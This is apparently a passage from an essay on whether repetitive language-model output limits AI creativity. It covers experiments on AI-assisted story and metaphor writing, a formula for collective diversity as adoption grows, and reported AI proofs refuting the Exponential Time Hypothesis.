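The composer example also shows that "range" can mean variety across different tasks or variety across repeated attempts at the same task. Composers build their reputations by writing different pieces for different occasions, not by writing many pieces for one commission. A model could likewise use one metaphor whenever it writes about time, another whenever it writes about hope, and so on for a thousand other topics, all of them fresh and apt. It would have no diversity on any single prompt but a wide range across prompts. So even if creativity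 requires range, running one prompt repeatedly may measure the wrong kind.

A wide range of outputs may be necessary for creativity, but it isn't sufficient, since a program that prints random words has an enormous range. A diversity score therefore can't measure creativity by itself. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when Wenger and Kenett raised the models' temperature in their comparison of people and models, the answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish that no longer met the requirements of the task. Lowering the temperature again would make the answers less diverse but more creative. So if models have grown more alike, as Patel and colleagues found, they could have lost good ideas, bad ideas or some of each.

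The argument's defenders have a better example. Suppose that every model, when asked for a metaphor about time, gives the same superb one, which no one had written before. It then spreads to wedding speeches, advertisements and school essays. Once 85% of new metaphors about time use it, its surprisal is only 0.23 bits. The metaphor is still apt, and the first model to produce it may well have done something creative. But originality depends on what already exists, and the later copies are not new to their audience.

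This example is closer to how people use models than the composer example is. ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025, according to figures that Patel and colleagues cite. A model that repeats a metaphor therefore reaches far more people than a person repeating it to friends, and can make it stale for a whole language.

Another way to measure variety is by how much each additional text adds to a collection. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays contributed about two to eight times more to the collection's variety of meaning than GPT-4 essays did. A GPT-4 essay could be as good as any human essay in the collection and still add little to its variety.

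Repetitive output is much better evidence about collective creativity (the range of new and valuable work a whole population produces) than about the creativity of a single model or answer.

### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this difference. In it, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote without help, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each without knowing that some writers had access to AI. "Usefulness" here means that a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book.

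| Change compared with stories written without AI | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, as a share of the range among unaided stories | +10.7% | +8.9% |

Stories written with access to AI were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than unaided stories, which suggests that writers stuck to what the model offered. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma because each writer does better by using the model, but the group produces a narrower set of stories.

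Readers found stories based on a model's ideas more novel than stories people had thought of alone. A model can therefore make each story more novel even while it makes the stories as a group less varied. However, someone who reads six stories has little chance of noticing that a plot is common among hundreds. Writers with low scores on the Divergent Association Task gained the most from the model's ideas, up to 10.7% in novelty, while those with the highest scores gained almost nothing. GPT-4's ideas were better than a weak writer's, but not clearly better than a strong writer's.

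The increase in similarity was modest, perhaps because people still wrote every story. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested what happens when a model writes the whole story. They split the process into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person took each stage, and in others a separate run of GPT-4 Turbo did. Non-expert readers rated the AI stories as more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 against 4.35 for the human ones. But the AI stories were less diverse, with an average distance between stories on the same prompt of 0.19, compared with 0.53 for the human ones. Two separate AI chains produced a story about a researcher for whom a conscious AI makes up for the loss of his daughter.

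Some of the human variety came from people not doing what the prompt asked. One writer abandoned the story's plan and described a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned the scene into an AI waking up for the first time, which brought the story back to the prompt and raised its creativity rating from 3.75 to 5.75. Strangers wrote the human stories by passing a text along, so the average rating is probably a poor guide to what one author could do with the same prompt.

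Li and colleagues then put a person into one stage of an otherwise automated chain. When the person wrote the plan, the final stories had a diversity of 0.36, and their creativity ratings did not differ significantly from those of the all-AI stories. When the person only reviewed the AI's drafts, diversity was 0.21, barely above the all-AI level. When the person made the revisions, diversity rose to 0.40, but the average creativity rating was 4.54, the lowest of these mixed arrangements.

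Dong and Yakura also found that AI's effect on diversity depends on who supplies the idea. In their metaphor experiment, the metaphors were less diverse as a group when the AI suggested them. When writers thought of their own metaphors and the AI only suggested explanations, the metaphors were about as diverse as those written without AI, although the explanations became more alike. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of websites that people make by describing them to an AI, cites a synthesis of earlier research that reaches the same conclusion.

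The ratings in Dong and Yakura's experiment suggest that AI ideas mostly improve weaker metaphors. Among native English speakers, the ideas raised scores for novelty and surprise by 7.5 points out of 100 near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 points near the top. Among non-native speakers, only about the lowest-scoring fifth improved. The average can therefore rise without much change in the best metaphors, which matter most to anyone looking for an exceptional idea.

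### What happens as more people use the same model?

A few people with AI assistance have a different effect on a population from a few million. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for the difference. Let $x$ be the share of people who use the AI. Let $D_H$ be the average distance between two unaided works, $D_A$ the average distance between two AI-assisted works, and $D_{HA}$ the average distance between an unaided work and an assisted one. Two works drawn at random are both unaided with probability $(1-x)^2$, both assisted with probability $x^2$, and one of each with probability $2x(1-x)$. The collective diversity is therefore

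$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_A + 2x(1-x) D_{HA}$$

Take made-up values of 0.6 for $D_H$, 0.2 for $D_A$ and 0.65 for $D_{HA}$:

| Share of people using the AI | Collective diversity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.39 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

The first half of the population to adopt the AI lowers diversity by less than 0.08, and the second half lowers it by more than 0.32, because early users' work differs from the unaided work around it, while late users' work mostly resembles what other users are already producing. With these values, the first few users slightly raise diversity. A writer who adopted a chatbot early could therefore have been right to feel that it made their work more distinctive, even though widespread use makes everyone's work more alike.

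Nguyen and colleagues estimated these distances for short stories and creative scientific hypotheses, with 50 works for each combination of task and way of working. Copying the AI's answer gave the largest gain in rated quality and the largest drop in diversity. Drafts that a person and the AI both worked on were more varied than copied answers, but less varied than what people produced alone.

One task was to explain why the stars might be vanishing one by one. People suggested that an artist was erasing an illusion, that a huge cloud was drifting past, and that aliens were draining the stars' energy. The model's answers included an invisible sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter. Each of the model's answers would be a decent suggestion in a brainstorming session, but the three are nearly the same idea.

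### Can models that agree still discover something new?

It is hard to tell whether an idea in a story or metaphor is new. Mathematics gives clearer evidence, because specialists know which problems are open and a computer can check a proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with $n$ yes-or-no variables can be true. Checking every combination of values takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis held that there is some fixed number $c$ above zero for which every algorithm needs $2^{cn}$ steps. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is

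$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent divided by $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed $c$, and the hypothesis is false.

Anthropic's paper followed within days. Models from two companies had reached the same conclusion, which was new to everyone else. Their agreement doesn't make either discovery less creative, just as the composer is no less creative for having been copied. Correct answers in mathematics also have to agree, because a hypothesis is either true or false.

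Specialists would not have predicted the conclusion from the state of their field. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, includes a note from about two years earlier that describes two similar conjectures about the limits of algorithms as "widely believed". One reason the note gives is that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. The introduction to the note says that it is dated and "that's the point."

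A new result can still rest on someone else's idea. OpenAI announced an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, that used an approach originally developed by the mathematician Diego Córdoba and his colleague Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba told Scientific American that the two of them were "a little bit in shock". In Boden's terms, the AI's work looks more like exploring an existing style of thinking than transforming it, though most human mathematics also explores existing styles.

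It can also be hard to identify the new idea in a proof. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) describes complaints about how badly OpenAI had written an earlier batch of papers. It adds that early human proofs are often no clearer, and expresses hope that simpler versions will eventually supply the intuition. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later. Evidently, people could understand and improve at least some of the ideas once they knew where to look.

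The successes were also selected from a much larger set of attempts. That earlier batch contained 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems, but according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. Human mathematicians fail at most major problems too, so the low success rate doesn't diminish the solutions. But the results show what models can achieve at their best, and are little evidence of how a typical attempt turns out.

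### When there is no proof to check

A writer has to judge whether a first idea is worth keeping. In the story-writing experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI revisers mostly kept it. Another language model labeled what each contributor did to the elements of a story, such as its characters and events. Rewording made up 44% of the AI's operations and adding detail another 10%. People removed an element (14% of their operations) or changed its identity or role in the story (8%) more often than the AI did.

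Every contributor, human or AI, had instructions to make the story as creative as possible. But the first revision in one all-AI chain kept essentially the same plot and mainly changed the phrasing and the main character's background. The average distance between AI stories rose slightly over the two revisions, but Li and colleagues attribute this largely to changes in wording.

This habit suggests a better version of the argument from repetition. A model may be able to produce many ideas but not search for them. If it accepts the first idea that comes up, and that idea is usually the most common one, it will rarely use the others. On this view, repetition comes more from poor searching and judging than from a shortage of ideas. This would also help explain the successes in mathematics, where a proof checker can reject a bad attempt that the model would have accepted.

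That explanation is still a conjecture. The revisions came from GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model than the ones that produced the proofs, and a language model did the labelling. A model that kept its first plot may also have been able to write others. And the habit doesn't outweigh the discoveries, which are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't produce anything both new and valuable.

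### Do results in mathematics carry over to fiction?

Repetition does more harm in fiction than in mathematics. One correct proof of a theorem is enough for everyone, and the theorem stays true if another model proves it again. A thousand stories with the same twist have less value than a thousand different ones, and the twist stops working once readers expect it. A model with repetitive output could therefore be remarkably good at mathematics and still write tedious novels.

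Judgments of model fiction depend partly on who the readers are. The people who preferred the AI stories in Li and colleagues' experiment were not experts. Patel and colleagues cite research in which models wrote fluent, stylistically complex short stories but scored below people for novelty, surprise and diversity in both expert and automated evaluations. The professional writers in the follow-up by Saakyan and colleagues also judged expressions by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 to be creative less often than human ones.

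This evidence is limited because the follow-up was small, both of its models date from 2025, and neither result shows how experts would judge a whole story by a current model. The experts and the other readers do not necessarily contradict each other, since they rated different texts by different models.

Still, experts have read more, so a plot that seems fresh to an occasional reader may be familiar to an editor. In Li and colleagues' experiment, each person rated only eight stories, all from different chains. They might read about the researcher and his lost daughter only once and find the story moving. A magazine editor who received the same plot from a dozen contributors in one week would probably reject them all, including the first, which might have been good enough to print on its own.
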